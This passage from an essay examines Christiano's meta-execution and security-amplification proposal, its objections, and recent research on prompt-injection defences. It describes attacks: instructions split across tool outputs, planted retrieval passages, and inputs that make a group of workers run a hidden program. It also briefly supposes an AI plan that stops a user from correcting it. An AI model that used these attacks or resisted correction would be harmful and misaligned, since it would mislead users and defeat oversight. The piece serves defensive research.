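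Christiano had trouble constructing a plausible example of such an argument. He also wasn't sure it would count as an attack, since people who understood exactly how it had persuaded them would still agree that it should have. But people can approve of their own reasoning and still be wrong, which weakens his second point. He thought the method was much more likely to fail earlier, because workers would be unable to judge arguments this way and would have to read them directly.

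A similar problem arises with gut reactions that nobody can explain. Some thought experiments might provoke an irrational answer from almost anyone. Christiano suggested asking the question many times with different details, and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. This helps if the details cause the irrational answer, but not if the intuition itself is wrong.

### Skills that need the whole sentence

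A good translator has usually learned from thousands of examples and can't explain most of what they know. Wei Dai, who discussed the proposal with Christiano at length, pointed out that translators can't use this knowledge when a sentence is divided up.

Christiano accepted that the translation will get worse if no translator can look at a whole French sentence, and that after enough rounds the group may not know French at all and may have to recommend a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He argued that the important question is whether enough copies of this overseer could still learn to do anything a more capable system could. If so, they could learn how to consult human translators safely and store what they found out.

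Someone later asked Christiano to show how a group would work out the meaning of an ambiguous sentence about unruly pupils, some of whom "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". He proposed trying every way of splitting the sentence in two, asking for the plausible meanings of each half, and then asking how well each pair of meanings fits together. He admitted that finding the sentence's less obvious reading would take a much deeper search, perhaps through a large database of examples.

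The number of questions depends on caching. If workers start afresh on every piece of the 20-word sentence, they must answer 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, questions about phrases. But the sentence contains only 209 different unbroken phrases, counting single words, so a scaffold that recognises repeats would need to ask about each one only once. Neither count includes the questions about how meanings fit together.

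Christiano was more optimistic about vision. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend that claim by describing two lines that meet at an angle. The argument continues until it depends on a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily, which suggests that a group could recognise the cat in the same way. But three informal rounds are very little evidence, and a debater who has seen the whole picture knows which details to bring up.

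Wei Dai's objection also applies to the skills that keep the group safe. Understanding what a user means and knowing when to check before acting depend on experience that people can't spell out, so workers who see only fragments may take requests too literally without realising it. Learning these skills from outside experts raises the same dilemma, because an expert who sees large pieces of an attacker's text might be fooled by it, and one who sees only small pieces can't pass on the skill.

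### Harmless steps that add up to harm

The argument for security amplification assumes that a group of cooperative workers is itself cooperative. Christiano knew that this might be false, and gave an example in which one worker answers "What does the user want?" and stores a description of the user's values. A colleague then answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound innocent, but the description is only a guess, and a plan that follows it as closely as possible might include stopping the user from correcting it. He proposed reminding the later worker that the values are a best guess and asking what to do in light of that. This works only if whoever writes the questions already knows which ones are dangerous.

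He also worried about ideas that spread through a large group because they are good at spreading. He thought further rounds of amplification could probably deal with them, but called the problem complicated and confusing.

An attacker could cause such failures on purpose. When Christiano offered a prize for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, one commenter pointed out that a group able to answer general questions can also run any program, including one hidden in its input. As in Hubinger's proof about strong HCH, no worker would need to see more than a cell or two of the tape. If a document led the group to treat it as a program, the attacker would control the result without corrupting any worker. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a collection of unintentionally programmable systems, argues that this ability appears in almost any reasonably complex system "unless actively prevented".

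A group that can run any program will run one given to it as input only if someone decides to follow the instructions. But William Saunders added that small views make such attacks harder to detect, because no worker sees enough of the input to recognise a program. Small views may therefore make the group as a whole less safe, even though they make each worker safer.

Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear to him that meta-execution could not work on its own. He didn't explain why in the note. Another commenter searched an alignment forum for recent discussion of the idea and found one passing mention in three years.

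### What recent experiments have tested

Developers who divide untrusted text among models usually give each model a whole document. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design in which a separate model reads each file and can return only a tightly restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system handles the other files. The model still reads the entire malicious file, so the design limits the damage without making that model less vulnerable to injection.

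Other researchers have combined separate readings by voting. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) explains that answering from each passage in isolation and then combining the answers makes it possible to prove how many corrupted passages a system can tolerate. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), attackers planted passages in a collection that a model searched to answer questions. The planted passages changed the answer 57.5% of the time when the model read the passages together. Reading them separately and taking a majority vote reduced this to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten. Adding defences to the search reduced it to 21.3%, but the system then took 11 times as long to answer.

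*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) found the same kind of partial protection for forecasts based on news articles. The system made one forecast from each article and one without any article, then took the median. This halved the effect of planted articles and made forecasts more accurate when nobody had planted any. A single planted article moved the average forecast by only 2.8 percentage points. Five moved it by 13.2, because there were only about seven forecasts, and controlling four is enough to control the median.

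Voting needs a majority of honest sources that answer the same question. Contract 212 has only one author, so no other sources can outvote the supplier on its terms. These experiments also tested false information more than instructions, and the pieces were whole passages or articles, far larger than those Christiano had in mind.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) comes closer in structure, because its system, ELBA, reads all data through recursive calls. The researchers made every subagent that received a planted instruction carry it out. None of the 735 attacks on each of three models succeeded, though the system completed fewer than half of the tasks. But the protection came from policies on what the program could do. Because the test treated every exposed subagent as hijacked, it can't show whether showing each subagent less text makes hijacking less likely.

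There is better evidence that pieces of text that are harmless alone can combine into an attack. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes job applicants who spread parts of an instruction through a CV, and the instruction takes effect when a screening model combines the sections. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that instructions split into incomplete pieces steered agents in 61.4% of attacks on average, compared with 32.8% for a similar attack that kept the instruction whole. They also found that the split attack could work even when the pieces arrived in separate tool outputs.

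In those attacks, one agent eventually had all the pieces in its context, which meta-execution would try to prevent. But the workers together have to work out what the whole text means, so they may still reassemble the instruction across many contexts. Inspecting each worker's actions might not reveal this. *AGATE* (2026) describes attacks made up of ordinary operations, such as reading a file and forwarding a message, that can be recognized as harmful only from their order, details and permissions.

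### A direct test

Nobody seems to have tested whether dividing untrusted text as finely as Christiano proposed makes a group of language models harder to attack. An experiment could use the supplier contracts and questions with known answers, such as whether the price can rise on renewal. Some contracts would contain planted instructions. The same model would do all the reading, without tools, so that differences in permissions couldn't affect the outcome.

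| Arrangement | Largest piece of the contract that any call reads | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The whole contract | How easy the model is to fool |
| Many calls, then a vote | The whole contract | The benefit of extra computation |
| Workers who return text | One sentence | The benefit of small pieces |
| Workers who return references | One sentence | The benefit of hiding answers as well |
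| Workers who return references | One or two words | Whether still smaller pieces help |

All but the first arrangement should have the same token budget. The attackers should know how each one works and be free to adapt, because an attack written for a single reader is a poor test of a group. The main result would be the number of attempts they need before one succeeds. A rise from 100 for whole contracts to 1,000 for sentences and 10,000 for words would mean that each step multiplies the difficulty, as Christiano hoped, while a rise from 100 to 110 and then 120 would hardly justify the extra work.

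Researchers could also train the model to fail on a rare phrase they chose, which would recreate the solitaire example. They could then check the records for any worker that had read or written the phrase. Christiano suggested something similar with human workers, who would try to make decisions without ever encountering a chosen idea, even when somebody was trying to show it to them.

The experiment would also have to measure accuracy on clean contracts, because a group that can no longer interpret a renewal clause would be secure but useless, as CaMeL was in *AgentDyn*.
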